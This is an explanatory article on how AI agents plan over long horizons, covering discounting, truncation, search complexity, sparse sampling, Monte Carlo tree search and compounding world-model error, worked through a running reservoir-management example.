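# How AI agents forecast long-run consequences of actions, and whether remote effects can be discounted

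## How an agent chooses by predicted outcomes

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is anything that selects actions that affect its surroundings. *Agent Design Space*, part of a textbook on artificial intelligence, describes a range of agents from thermostats to companies with several goals. A thermostat responds only to the temperature it measures now. Many of the more complex agents choose by predicted outcomes. They compare the probable consequences of each available action and take the action whose consequences score best. Route planners and chess programs work roughly like this. On many accounts of rational choice, a government should decide whether to build a dam in the same way.

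An agent that chooses by predicted outcomes must decide how to handle consequences that continue far into the future. It can stop predicting at some point, give later consequences less weight, or find a way to account for all of them. Engineers face this choice because computing time and forecast accuracy are limited. Economists face it when they set a discount rate for public projects, and moral philosophers face it when they ask whether a harm to people not yet born matters less than the same harm today. These fields share a lot of mathematics and sometimes use the same formula for different reasons.

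### The decision loop and its vocabulary

The agent lists the available actions, predicts what each would lead to, scores the predicted outcomes, and takes the action whose predicted outcome scored best. It then observes what happened and starts again.

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from numerical rewards, has precise terms for describing this kind of choice. A *state* is the situation at a given moment, ideally described in enough detail that knowing what happened earlier would not improve predictions of what comes next. An *action* is something the agent can do in that state. A *reward* is a number that scores a single step. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. It may pick one action outright or, as Bista (2026) notes in *Reinforcement Learning*, assign probabilities to several. The agent uses its *world model* to predict what will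 follow from taking an action in a given state.

An action rarely has only one possible result, so the agent usually predicts several outcomes, each with a probability. To score the action, it multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds the products. This sum is the action's *expected value*. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) presents the agent's whole task as an instance of the principle of maximum expected utility, in which the agent chooses the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards.

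That sum is the expected value of the *return*, the total of the rewards from a given moment on. In most of the field the return is discounted:

Gₜ = rₜ + γ·rₜ₊₁ + γ²·rₜ₊₂ + γ³·rₜ₊₃ + …

Here rₜ is the reward for the action taken at step t, and γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay. If γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, and if γ = 1, every reward counts in full, however late. Murphy describes two purposes for the discount factor. It keeps the return finite when the steps never end, provided γ is below 1 and the rewards have an upper limit, and it favours reaching a goal sooner. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17.

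The *horizon* is the number of future steps an agent considers. *Agent Design Space* calls an agent myopic if it looks only one step ahead. Other agents look a fixed number of steps ahead, look as far as it takes to reach some goal, or plan as though they will run forever. A discount factor γ below 1 has a similar effect to a horizon, but without a sharp cutoff. Rewards count for little when they are much more than 1/(1−γ) steps away, a distance called the effective horizon.

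A *value function* estimates the expected return from a given situation onwards:

V(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s]

E is the expected value, and the bar means "given that the state at step t is s". An action can earn a high reward now but lead to a state with low value. Bista gives the example of a low-battery drone that provides network coverage from the air. Staying above a crowd of users earns the highest reward now, but leaving to recharge may lead to a better total. Because Gₜ = rₜ + γ·Gₜ₊₁, an agent with a good value function can predict a single step and add the reward for that step to the discounted value of the state where it ends up. That value stands in for all later rewards, so the quality of the choice depends on how accurate it is.

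Many such agents learn a policy or a value function over thousands of practice runs, then use it to look up what to do instead of running the loop at each decision. They have already compared outcomes during training.

### A reservoir as a running example

An agent running a reservoir might choose each morning among 10 water releases, from a trickle (release 1) to fully open gates (release 10). Its choice affects tomorrow's supply to the town downstream. It also affects the risk of a flood next month, because water kept back today takes up room that a storm might need, and the reservoir's capacity in 50 years, by changing how much silt builds up.

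The effect on silting is the least familiar of these. Rivers carry sediment, which settles in the still water behind a dam and takes up storage space. How quickly this happens depends partly on when and how operators release water. Kondolf and colleagues (2014) describe sluicing, in which operators move high flows through the reservoir too fast for sediment to settle, and drawdown flushing, in which they lower the water until the river scours up old deposits and carries them out through low gates. These measures have immediate drawbacks. At the Upper Atbara Dam in Sudan, operators usually hold the water at its minimum level for six weeks in July and August to sluice sediment through. According to *Seasonal forecasts offer economic benefit for hydrological decision making in semi-arid regions*, this reduces energy production by about 13% in a normal year.

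Estimates of how much reservoir capacity the world loses to sediment differ a good deal. NIGLAS's *Study Reveals High Sedimentation Risk in Global Small Reservoirs* (2026), from a geography institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, gives a loss of 7.3% per decade. UN University's *Trapped Sediment Robbing World's Large Dams of Vital Water Storage Capacity* gives 0.36% of original capacity per year for large dams, says this may be conservative, and reports that most earlier estimates were between 0.5% and 1%. The NIGLAS figure is probably higher partly because it includes small reservoirs, which silt up faster. At constant rates, these figures imply a loss of between 18% and 50% over 50 years, or a little over a third at the NIGLAS rate. One day's loss at that rate is only about 0.002% of capacity, but the losses add up because silt stays unless somebody removes it.

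Researchers already train agents on problems much like this one. *Gym4ReaL* (Salaorni, Bonetti et al., 2025) is a set of simulated control tasks modelled on real applications. In one task, the agent decides each day how much water a dam should release. The state consists of the water level, a moving average of past demand, and the time of year. The reward has terms for meeting the day's demand, preventing overflow and avoiding shortage, and it penalizes releases that are physically impossible or exceed demand. Each test episode lasts one year.

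That design includes supply and overflow but leaves sediment out of both the state and the reward, and a year would be too short for sediment to matter much. This seems reasonable for a benchmark of learning algorithms, but it shows how easily a remote effect can drop out of a decision without anyone arguing that it is unimportant. A designer can remove the effect by ending the episode early, leaving it out of the state, or giving it no term in the reward. Even an agent with an unlimited horizon would ignore silting if its reward didn't include storage capacity.

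Combining several aims into a single reward also requires deciding how much each aim counts relative to the others. The reservoir agent has a single score, so somebody has already decided how many points it loses for a flood. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Water Management* (2025) instead uses separate rewards for hydropower, irrigation, water supply and environmental preservation when planning dam releases. This produces a set of best policies with different trade-offs, and someone still has to pick one.

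### Probability, date and omission

Suppose the agent has narrowed the choice to release 4, which matches the town's demand, and release 7, which makes more room for storm water but wastes some of the released water. The waste lowers the first day's reward by 3 points. A flood 30 days from now would subtract 500 points, and its probability is 2% after release 4 and 1% after release 7. These numbers are invented, and the calculation ignores silting for now.

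An agent that maximises undiscounted expected value multiplies the 500 points by each probability. Release 7 reduces the expected flood damage from 10 points to 5, which outweighs the 3 points the agent gives up, so it picks release 7. Multiplying by 1% or 2% does not discount the future, because the agent would do the same for a flood due tonight.

With a discount factor of 0.95 per day, a flood 30 days away has a weight of 0.95³⁰, or about 0.21, so the gain of 5 points shrinks to about 1.1. That is less than 3, so the agent switches to release 4, even though the flood is as large and as likely as before.

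An agent with a seven-day horizon also picks release 4, because it doesn't include the flood in its calculation. Leaving out all effects beyond some limit is called *truncation*. The limit can be on something other than time. For example, an agent might ignore every event with a probability below one in ten thousand, or every effect that its world model cannot foresee.

Discounting and truncation lead to the same choice here only because of the numbers used. If the flood were ten times as bad, the discounted gain would rise to about 10.7 points, enough for the first agent to switch back to release 7. The agent with the seven-day horizon would still pick release 4, even if the flood were going to destroy the town, because it gives zero weight to effects beyond its horizon, however large they are.

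*Reinforcement Learning* (Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, 1996) gives an example in which an agent's choice depends on how it counts future rewards, even though the facts and probabilities stay the same. The agent can take one of three routes. The first soon starts to give 2 points per step, the second gives 10 per step after a longer delay, and the third gives 11 per step but starts one step after the second. With a horizon of five steps, the routes score 6, 0 and 0, so the agent takes the first. With no fixed horizon and a discount factor of γ = 0.9, they score 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5, so it takes the second. If it maximizes only its long-run average reward, it takes the third.

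An expected value weights each outcome by its probability, so an agent that gave a 1% risk the same weight as a certainty would not be maximising expected value. Truncation and weighting by date are extra steps, and whoever builds them in needs to justify them. The justification might be moral, that later outcomes really do matter less. Economists and philosophers speak of *pure time preference* when an outcome gets less weight only because it comes later, and not because it is less likely or smaller. The justification might also be practical, for instance that the agent's forecasts beyond some date are worthless, or that its search would otherwise never finish. A practical justification can be good without implying anything about whether the neglected effects matter.

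People confuse these operations partly because the discount factor can stand for more than one of them. Kaelbling and colleagues list three readings of γ: an interest rate, the probability of living another step, and a mathematical trick that keeps an infinite sum finite. Murphy likewise describes 1−γ as the assumed probability that the interaction will end at the next step. Under the survival reading, discounting is a form of probability weighting. If the dam really had a 5% chance each day of closing permanently, its chance of still operating after 30 days would be 0.95³⁰, and the agent would be right to give less weight to later rewards that depend on it.

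But a dam with a 5% chance of closing each day would last only about 20 days on average. If a designer sets γ to 0.95 because the agent then learns faster, the weights don't match the real dam's chance of survival and can't be justified that way. Reading the weights as survival probabilities can also count the same doubt twice, if the forecast of a 1% flood risk already allows for the chance that the dam will have closed. One way to separate the readings is to suppose that the effect were certain to arrive. A weight that stands for probability alone would then rise to 1. If the weight stays below 1, it reflects something besides probability.

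The reservoir's possible flood is fairly near but improbable, so weighting by probability greatly reduces its importance in the agent's decision, while a mild discount for delay barely changes it. Silting is almost certain but very far off, so its probability gives the agent almost no reason to ignore it. Any case for ignoring it must depend on how far off it is, how hard it is to forecast its effects on people, or how little one day's release contributes to it.

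An agent that tried to consider every consequence would still face three difficulties. First, the number of possible plans multiplies with every step. If the agent can choose among 10 water releases each day, it has 100 possible plans for two days and 1,000 for three. Comparing them takes time, and *Agent Design Space* notes that it is not much use to spend 10 minutes working out what was the best thing to do 10 minutes ago. Second, predictions get worse further into the future. To look a month ahead, the agent typically makes a *rollout*, a simulated future in which the world model bases each prediction on its previous ones, so an error in tomorrow's water level carries over into the forecast for the day after. Third, the consequences may never end, in which case the agent could never add them all up. If a dam stops sediment from reaching the coast, a river delta may sink, and people who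 would have farmed there live somewhere else and have different children. Some philosophers conclude that nobody has adequate grounds for judging which of two acts has the better consequences overall, a problem they call cluelessness.

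## How the number of plans grows, and how search is cut down

An agent with perfect foresight could still fail to find the best plan, because there may be too many plans to compare. Suppose the agent could consult an oracle that immediately gives the correct value of any plan the agent describes. No world model is that accurate, but the agent would have nothing left to predict, so the work of making a decision could be measured by the number of times it consults the oracle.

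### Counting plans

If the agent will take exactly one of n actions, it asks n questions and picks the action with the highest value. For the reservoir's 10 releases, it asks 10 questions. Scoring each action separately for water supply and flood safety would double the number to 20, provided the agent can add the two scores.

Evaluating combinations of actions takes more work, because two actions together may be worth more or less than the sum of their separate values. Flushing silt out of a reservoir and filling it for the dry season might each be worthwhile, but doing one undoes much of the other. So the agent has to evaluate every combination. With n actions, there are n(n+1)/2 sets of one or two actions. There are 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets of any size, or 15 for four actions, since each action is either in the set or out of it.

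Order matters too, because emptying the reservoir before a storm has a very different effect from emptying it afterwards. With four actions, there are 4 plans that use one action, 12 that use two, 24 that use three and 24 that use all four, for a total of 64. With n actions, the total grows roughly in line with n!, the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n.

| Number of actions | Sets of one or two actions | Sets of any size | Ordered plans of any length |
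|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 55 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 20 | 210 | 1,048,575 | about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ |

The number of sets of one or two actions grows polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of n. The numbers in the last two columns grow exponentially or faster. As a rule of thumb, computer scientists treat polynomial growth as manageable and exponential growth as unmanageable.

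The plans in the table use each action at most once, but the reservoir agent chooses a release every day and can repeat earlier choices. Ten possible releases on each of 30 days give 10³⁰ plans. A computer that checked a billion of them per second would need about 32 trillion years, more than 2,000 times the age of the universe. If each day can also be dry, wet or stormy, there are 30 combinations of release and weather per day, and 30³⁰, or about 2 × 10⁴⁴, possible sequences for the month.

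These totals overstate the difficulty of some problems. Suppose that only the date and the water level matter, and that the agent rounds the level to one of 1,000 values. Huge numbers of plans then lead to the same level on the same day, and the best way to continue from there doesn't depend on how the water got there. The agent can therefore use a method called dynamic programming, in which it finds the best release for each level on the last day, then works backwards one day at a time. Each day requires 1,000 × 10 × 3 = 30,000 small calculations, so the whole month requires 900,000. *Graph Sparse Sampling* (Lev-Yehudi and Indelman, 2026) notes that problems with a finite number of states and actions can be solved in polynomial time if the agent can observe the whole state.

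Working backwards saves effort only when the agent can describe its situation with a few numbers, because the list of states can otherwise become enormous. A river with 10 reservoirs, each at one of 1,000 levels, has 10³⁰ combinations of levels, as many as there were plans for a single reservoir.

### What the complexity results show

Complexity theory is the branch of computer science that studies how the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. It has several discouraging results about prediction and planning.

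One concerns Bayesian networks, diagrams in which arrows show which variables depend directly on which others. The reservoir agent could use such a network to calculate the chance of a flood from rainfall, soil moisture and today's release. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that calculating these probabilities exactly is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Unless computers can also solve all those problems in polynomial time, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can do this calculation quickly for every Bayesian network. In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that approximating the probabilities to a guaranteed accuracy is also NP-hard.

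Planning seems to be harder still. In its standard form, the agent has a list of actions, each with its conditions and effects, and must work out whether any sequence of them reaches a goal. This problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no time limit. One reason it is hard is that a problem with a short description can require a very long plan. Thirty on/off switches have about a billion joint settings, and the only route to the goal may pass through most of them. This is consistent with the quick backward calculation for the reservoir, because that calculation takes time polynomial in the number of states, and here the number of states is exponential in the length of the problem's description.

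Planning gets harder if the agent can't see the whole state. A reservoir operator has to infer the depth of silt from occasional soundings, so a good plan must specify what to do after every possible series of readings. If such a problem has no final step, finding the exact best plan is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can do it in every case, even with unlimited time. With a discount factor below 1, an agent can still get as close to the best plan as it likes by planning a large enough finite number of steps ahead.

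The agent may not even be able to verify that a plan it is given is the best. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, by Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, compares how hard it is to check a plan against several ethical principles. Their utilitarian principle permits a plan only if no reachable final state scores higher than the one the plan leads to. Checking this is PSPACE-complete, because the agent has to rule out the existence of a better reachable state. Checking that a plan contains no forbidden action only requires looking at each action once. A rule against causing avoidable harm is harder to check than it might seem, because the agent has to determine whether leaving out some of the plan's actions would have prevented the harm, and a plan with 10 actions has 1,024 subsets to consider.

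Using rules doesn't necessarily avoid the computation needed to predict consequences, because somebody has to find the right rules first, perhaps by making those predictions. Stenseke and Balkenius combined the two approaches in a simulation, described in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*. They gave simple programs 10 situations in which each available action had a fixed value between −40 and +40, initially unknown to the program. One program tried every action and, whenever a situation came up again, compared all the recorded values. Another also tried every action but then stored the best one as a rule for next time, and it reached the same results with a twentieth of the computation. This method saves computation only if the same situations recur with the same consequences, which is true of some daily water releases but not of a decision to build a dam.

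All these complexity results concern the worst case. Assuming the usual conjectures, no method can be both fast and reliably optimal for every problem, but typical problems may still be easy. In a Bayesian network that forms a simple chain, with each day's water level depending only on the previous day's, the calculation takes time proportional to n·v² for n variables with v values each. For 30 days and 1,000 levels, that is about 30 million operations, which a laptop can do in moments. The calculation becomes hard in networks where many variables depend on many others.

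An engineer can often make a hard problem easy by leaving out some of these dependencies. That may be the right decision, but the agent then has the best plan for a simplified river. Solving the simplified problem perfectly won't help if the real river has an important connection the engineer left out. Each practical method below either simplifies the problem in this way or gives up the guarantee of finding the best plan.

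### Stopping early, and the horizon effect

The oldest method is to search a few steps ahead and estimate the rest. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, traces it to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing, who combined a search function with an evaluation function that scored each chess position. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, still used this design.

With three days of lookahead, the reservoir agent considers only 10³ = 1,000 sequences of releases, or 27,000 branches if it includes the three types of weather. At the end of each branch, it uses its value function to estimate the return from day four onwards. It then works backwards, averaging over the weather and choosing the best release at each point, to find the best release for today. Tomorrow it repeats the calculation with a new third day. A chess program does much the same, except that it assumes its opponent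 will choose the reply worst for the program, an approach called minimax.

This method has a characteristic failure, which *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (Berliner, 1973) named the horizon effect. It comes from an interaction between the evaluation function and the rule for ending the search. Suppose a chess program looks three moves ahead, counting both players' moves, and one of its bishops has no escape. The program finds that pushing a pawn first forces a reply, which delays the bishop's capture until after the third move. The bishop is still on the board when the search stops, so the program counts it as safe and gives up the pawn. On its next turn, the search again shows the bishop being captured, and the program may sacrifice a rook to delay the loss further. Some early programs did this five or six moves in a row and went from well ahead to hopelessly behind.

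The effect is worse than simple short-sightedness. A program that couldn't detect the threat at all would probably have kept its pawn and rook. This program detects the threat and gives up both to delay it beyond the depth of its search.

A program may also take a small advantage immediately because the larger one it could get by waiting lies beyond the cut-off. In a chess endgame, it might push a pawn and trade it for a knight, when making two quiet bishop moves first would have let the pawn become a queen.

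A reservoir agent with a seven-day horizon could make the first kind of mistake. For example, heavy rain might be filling the reservoir. A large release today would flood some fields, but holding the water back would make the dam overflow on day eight and flood the town. If the value function treats stored water purely as an asset, holding back scores better. Tomorrow the overflow will be within the seven-day horizon, but the reservoir may have less room and the agent may have fewer good options.

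Chess programmers reduced the problem by letting the search continue past the cut-off when the position was unsettled, for instance when a capture was imminent. This helps with captures but misses quieter threats, such as a move that traps a piece. Some programs also extended the most promising line by two more moves to check whether its apparent advantage lasted. This catches a delay of one turn but can miss a longer one. Searching deeper also leaves a cut-off, only further ahead. A better value function addresses the cause more directly, since one that rates a full reservoir in a wet month as dangerous will give the delaying plan a low score.

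### Sparse sampling

A cut-off limits the depth of the search but not its width. Three types of weather are manageable, but tomorrow's inflow could take any of thousands of values. *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2002) showed that an agent doesn't need to consider them all. The agent only needs a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a reward and one randomly chosen next state.

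For each action, the agent runs the simulator C times. From each of the resulting states it again tries every action C times, and so on down to depth H. It sets the value of the final states to zero, or to an estimate if it has a value function, and works backwards with this formula:

V̂ₕ(s) = max over a of [ R(s,a) + γ · (1/C) · Σ V̂ₕ₋₁(s′) ]

Here V̂ₕ(s) is the estimated value of state s with h steps left, R(s,a) is the immediate reward for action a, and the sum runs over the C sampled next states s′. The agent averages over the samples for each action and keeps the best one.

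With k actions, this takes on the order of (kC)ᴴ steps. The number of states doesn't appear in the formula. Similarly, the sample an opinion poll needs for a given accuracy hardly depends on whether the country has five million people or fifty million. The samples may represent the possible inflows poorly, but the agent only needs a good estimate of the average value that follows each release.

The number of futures still grows exponentially with depth. With 10 releases and five samples of each, the agent looks at 50 futures for one day, 125,000 for three days and about 780 billion for seven. The theoretical guarantee requires far more. Suppose there are 10 actions, rewards are at most 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, so that no return can exceed 10, and the agent wants to come within 1 point of the best possible policy. Under the formulas given by Kearns and colleagues, the agent must look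 79 steps ahead and take about 60 billion samples per action at every point, or roughly 10⁹³⁰ samples in total. This is impossible in practice, but the theorem is interesting because it proves that the amount of computation need not depend on the number of states.

Even on easy problems, sparse sampling can require too many simulator calls for its guarantee to be practical. *Planning in Markov Decision Processes with Gap-Dependent Sample Complexity* (2020) reports that it needs at least 8 billion calls on a small test problem with 200 states and five actions. Each action leads to one of two possible next states, so an agent that knew the probabilities could update the value of every state with about 2,000 calculations per step of lookahead. Sparse sampling makes sense only when there are too many states to list.

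Kearns and colleagues also proved that any planner with only a simulator faces exponential growth in the worst case. Their proof uses a tree in which the agent goes left or right at every step and only one final position, chosen at random, carries a reward. Nothing along the way indicates which one it is. With 30 steps there are about a billion final positions, and the agent can do no better than try them until it finds the right one. The result applies to agents that must handle every possible problem. Most real problems offer some clues, such as rising water before a flood.

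An agent can shorten the search by taking fewer samples at deeper levels, since discounting makes distant rewards count for less. One such scheme reduces the running time to its square root, so a search of 780 billion futures shrinks to under a million. The agent can also merge branches that reach the same state at the same depth. If it can reach only N₀ different states, no level of the tree then has more than N₀ states.

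Merging rarely works when states are continuous, because two simulations almost never end at exactly the same water level. Lev-Yehudi and Indelman's planner instead shares simulated futures between actions. At each step, it draws one set of possible next states and evaluates all the candidate actions against it, giving each next state more weight under actions that make it more likely. A water level of 60% tomorrow could follow from releases 4, 5 or 6, so the agent can use one simulated future to evaluate all three.

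If the shared states represent the results of every action well enough, the number of simulator calls guaranteed to be enough grows with the fifth power of the planning depth. Doubling the depth then multiplies that number by 32, whereas in a tree it squares it. But the method relies on overlap between the shared states and the results of each action. If release 10 empties the reservoir, the agent can learn almost nothing about that release from futures with a water level near 60%. Lev-Yehudi and Indelman acknowledge that a poor choice of shared states can make the planner use most of its computation in the wrong places.

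In one experiment, the new planner steered a simulated object through a rotating frame of reference, using 64 candidate actions per state and 512 shared states per step. It took between 0.2 and 0.7 seconds per decision and did at least as well as two tree-based planners that had up to a second. In a simulated moon landing, the tree-based planners were strongest when planning time was very short. Part of the new planner's advantage probably comes from running well on graphics processors, which do many similar calculations at once.

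### Monte Carlo tree search

Sparse sampling tries every action equally often, including obviously bad ones. Monte Carlo tree search, which dates from 2006, concentrates on the actions that have gone well so far. Plaat, who had worked on game programs since student days, describes how strange this seemed. Researchers had learned that a program must examine every move, because a harmless-looking one might lead to an attack many moves later. The new method deliberately skipped moves, and it played the board game Go much better than minimax programs did.

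The search repeats four steps, which *Planning Task Shielding* (2026) summarizes. The agent follows the tree of explored actions down to its edge (selection) and adds a new state there (expansion). It then estimates that state's value, usually by simulating what happens next under a simple policy (simulation), and updates the average value of every action that led there (backpropagation). After thousands of repetitions, it takes whichever action at the top of the tree looks best.

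The selection step has to balance promising actions against neglected ones. A popular rule, called UCT, chooses the action with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + C · √( ln N(s) / N(s,a) )

where Q(s,a) is the average result of action a in state s, N(s) is the number of visits to the state, N(s,a) is the number of times the agent tried the action there, and C is a constant, typically √2 if results lie between 0 and 1. Suppose that after 100 visits, release 4 has an average of 0.70 from 60 tries and release 7 has 0.60 from 10 tries. Release 4 scores 0.70 + 0.39 = 1.09 and release 7 scores 0.60 + 0.96 = 1.56, so the agent tries release 7 next. If release 7 keeps doing badly, its bonus shrinks and the agent returns to release 4.

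The method became much stronger when researchers combined it with neural networks that had learned from experience which moves to try and how good a position was. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by the AI company DeepMind, used this combination to beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Its successor AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), AlphaZero evaluated 80,000 positions per second, while Stockfish, the leading conventional program that it defeated, evaluated 70 million. AlphaZero made up for examining almost 900 times fewer positions by choosing better where to search. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, which searched inside a model that it had learned itself and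 so did not need to be given the rules of the game.

The method can work poorly when an excellent plan looks bad until its very end. Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, analysed an example in which the agent can either stop or continue at each of 25 steps. Stopping at the first step earns 0.96, stopping at the second earns 0.92, and so on down to zero at the last. If the agent never stops, it earns 1. Each later stop earns less than the one before, so the agent's averages steer it away from the best path.

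Orseau and Munos proved that one variant of UCT needs at least 2¹⁰²⁴ attempts to first reach the reward of 1. Trying every path in a tree of that depth would take 2²⁵, or about 34 million, attempts. They obtained a similar result for AlphaZero's selection rule, which needs 2²⁰⁴⁸ attempts with only 20 steps. That proof assumes that the program initially weights the two actions equally and has no learned value estimates, so it doesn't describe AlphaZero as people used it.

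The agent in this example loses only 0.04 by stopping at once, so the failure is greater in computing time than in reward. It still matters for long-term planning, because many worthwhile projects bring growing losses as they proceed and produce benefits only when they are complete. Flushing a reservoir partly fits this pattern, because electricity output falls for weeks before the operators gain any extra storage.

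It is unclear how often such traps occur. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) reasonably points out that these worst-case results don't explain why UCT worked so well in Go with a limited number of attempts. A learned value function that recognises partial progress can also lead the agent through a trap. But *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that tree search with a biased value function or world model may repeatedly choose branches that look good only because of the error, which makes the agent more confident in a bad choice.

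### Planning in larger units

People planning a trip to another city choose between the train and the car first, and leave the individual footsteps until later. Agents can do something similar by planning over subgoals, such as "bring the reservoir down to 60%", or over *options*. An option is a policy for part of a task, with rules for when the agent may start it and when it ends. The agent searches over sequences of options, and each option's policy chooses the individual actions.

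Planning through intermediate targets can greatly reduce the search. Suppose the reservoir agent divides its 30 days into five blocks of six days and considers 10 possible target levels for the end of each block. There are 10⁵ = 100,000 sequences of targets. To find out how to get from one target to the next, the agent must also check 10⁶ sequences of daily releases from each of 10 starting levels in each block, or about 50 million in total. That is a lot of work for a daily decision, but it is manageable, unlike checking all 10³⁰ sequences of releases over the full 30 days. Once the agent has learned good policies for moving between levels, it can reuse them every month.

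The savings come from ignoring most plans, and the best plan may be among those ignored. If the ideal level at the end of the second block is 64% and the agent considers only 60% and 70%, it won't find that level however long it searches. An agent that commits to a target for six days may also keep filling the reservoir after an unexpected storm warning on day two, unless it can interrupt the option. Somebody has to choose the subgoals, or the agent has to learn them. If none of them involves silt, the agent can't plan a flushing operation.

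*Learning Multi-Timescale Abstractions for Hierarchical Combinatorial Planning* (2026) combines this approach with tree search over subgoals, using a learned model to predict the result of pursuing each one. The paper divides the error in a plan's estimated value into three parts: errors in the model, errors in the value function at the cut-off, and random error from running a limited number of simulations. More computing time reduces the random error but doesn't correct errors in the model, so at some point further search stops being useful.

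Larger units also reduce the number of predictions needed for a long horizon. An agent that plans in six-day steps reaches the end of a 30-day month with five predictions instead of 30. This makes the forecast more accurate if the agent can predict the result of a six-day step better than it can by chaining six daily predictions.

### How language-model agents plan

Many agents in use in 2025 and 2026 rely on large language models, which are neural networks trained to continue text. These agents often plan more loosely than the programs described so far. A typical agent reads its goal and a record of what has happened, writes down a few possible plans, and describes in words what it expects each to lead to. It picks one, carries out the first step or two with its tools, reads the results and revises the plan. The same model proposes the actions, predicts their consequences and judges the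 outcomes, so it serves as the policy, the world model and the value function.

This keeps the search small because the agent never lists most of the possible plans. If it writes five plans of 30 daily steps each, it has only 150 steps to predict. Even if it writes five new plans for the remaining days every morning, it predicts only 2,325 steps over the month. The method also resembles planning in larger units, since a single line such as "lower the reservoir before the storm season" can stand for weeks of daily decisions.

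The agent can no longer be sure that a good plan is among the five. The proposals come from one model and may be variations on the same idea. There is some evidence of this from work on mathematical and logical reasoning. *DeepSearch* (2025) describes how language models that simply generate one attempt after another tend to settle into likely but similar lines of reasoning, and seldom reach the deeper ones. Its remedy is to use tree search during training, so that the model explores promising branches first and is further encouraged to follow long chains of steps. When no attempt succeeds, the model learns from a wrong attempt in which it was especially confident. A program can check the answers to reasoning problems, which makes such training much easier than it would be for a plan whose results take 50 years to appear.

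Agents can also run a tree search over pieces of text when they make a decision, expanding several lines of thought and dropping the weak ones. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes this as potentially useful, including for checking a model's work, but not as a direct replacement for training a better policy. As in a board game, the search is only as good as the scores that guide it, and a language model that missed a problem when writing a plan may well miss it again when scoring the plan.

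Frequent replanning makes up for much of this. An agent that misjudges the inflow on Monday sees the water level on Tuesday and can adjust, so it doesn't need a perfect 30-day plan to act sensibly today. But it can only correct mistakes that show up in its observations while there is still time to act. An agent that checks the water level every morning but has no measurements of the silt could replan daily for decades without seeing a reason to flush the reservoir.

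## How prediction error grows with distance in time

An agent with no oracle to supply the value of each plan has to predict where the plan leads, usually with a rollout. After the first step, the world model starts each prediction from a state that is already slightly wrong. It adds a new error and carries forward the old one, which may grow or shrink. Researchers call this compounding error, and *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) still lists it among the field's persistent challenges.

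### A bound on compounding error

Let ε be the largest error the model can make in one step from a correct starting state. Let L be its sensitivity, which mathematicians call a Lipschitz constant: if two starting states differ by a distance d, the predictions from them differ by at most L·d. If eₖ is the error after k steps, then

eₖ₊₁ ≤ L·eₖ + ε

The first term is the old error after the model has stretched or shrunk it, and the second is the new error. If the agent measures the initial state perfectly, the error is at most ε after one step, ε(1 + L) after two and ε(1 + L + L²) after three. Multiplying such a sum by L and subtracting the original cancels all but two terms, so after H steps

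error ≤ ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᴴ⁻¹) = ε(Lᴴ − 1)/(L − 1)

If L is exactly 1, the sum is εH. An error in the initial measurement adds at most Lᴴ times its size to the prediction error. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) showed that L is central to the error in both multi-step predictions and the values an agent derives from them.

With ε = 0.01, the bound depends far more on L than on anything else:

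| Sensitivity L | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 | 1,378 |

At L = 0.9, the error never exceeds ε/(1 − L) = 0.1, because at that size each step removes as much error as it adds. In a full reservoir, for example, if the forecast level is too high, the model predicts more water going over the spillway, which brings the forecast back down. When the water is below the spillway, L is close to 1, and errors in the predicted inflow add up. At L = 1.1, existing errors can grow at each step, and after 50 steps the bound is more than 100 times as large as at L = 0.9.

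These figures describe the worst case, in which every new error pushes in the same direction. If the directions are random, the errors partly cancel, and at L = 1 the typical total after 50 steps is about 0.01 × √50, or 0.07, instead of 0.5. Real errors also stop growing eventually, because the water can't rise far above the top of the dam. On a scale from 0 (empty) to 1 (full), a bound of 11.6 means only that the forecast may be worthless.

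### Error growth in learned world models

*SmallWorlds* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2025) measured how errors accumulate in simulated physics tasks, such as an object spinning or moving in a circle. The simulations have no randomness, and the models receive every position and velocity, so missing information can't explain a wrong prediction. The researchers trained four types of neural network on the same randomly collected episodes. They gave each network 10 true steps, then had it predict the next 90 from its own output and the actions taken. They ran the same test on other tasks, including the video game Pong. The table shows the mean squared error over the 90 steps, which can be compared within a column but not between columns.

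| World model | Spin | Circular motion | Rotation | Pong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent state-space model | 341.6 | 0.823 | 0.084 | 1,094.9 |
| Transformer | 64.1 | 0.978 | 0.023 | 545.7 |
| MoSim | 0.632 | 0.0012 | 0.00000013 | 2,683.9 |
| Diffusion Forcing | 2.32 | 0.018 | 0.0012 | 332.8 |

MoSim learns physics-style equations for how the state changes. Its error on circular motion is almost 700 times smaller than the recurrent model's, but MoSim is the worst of the four models at Pong, where things change abruptly.

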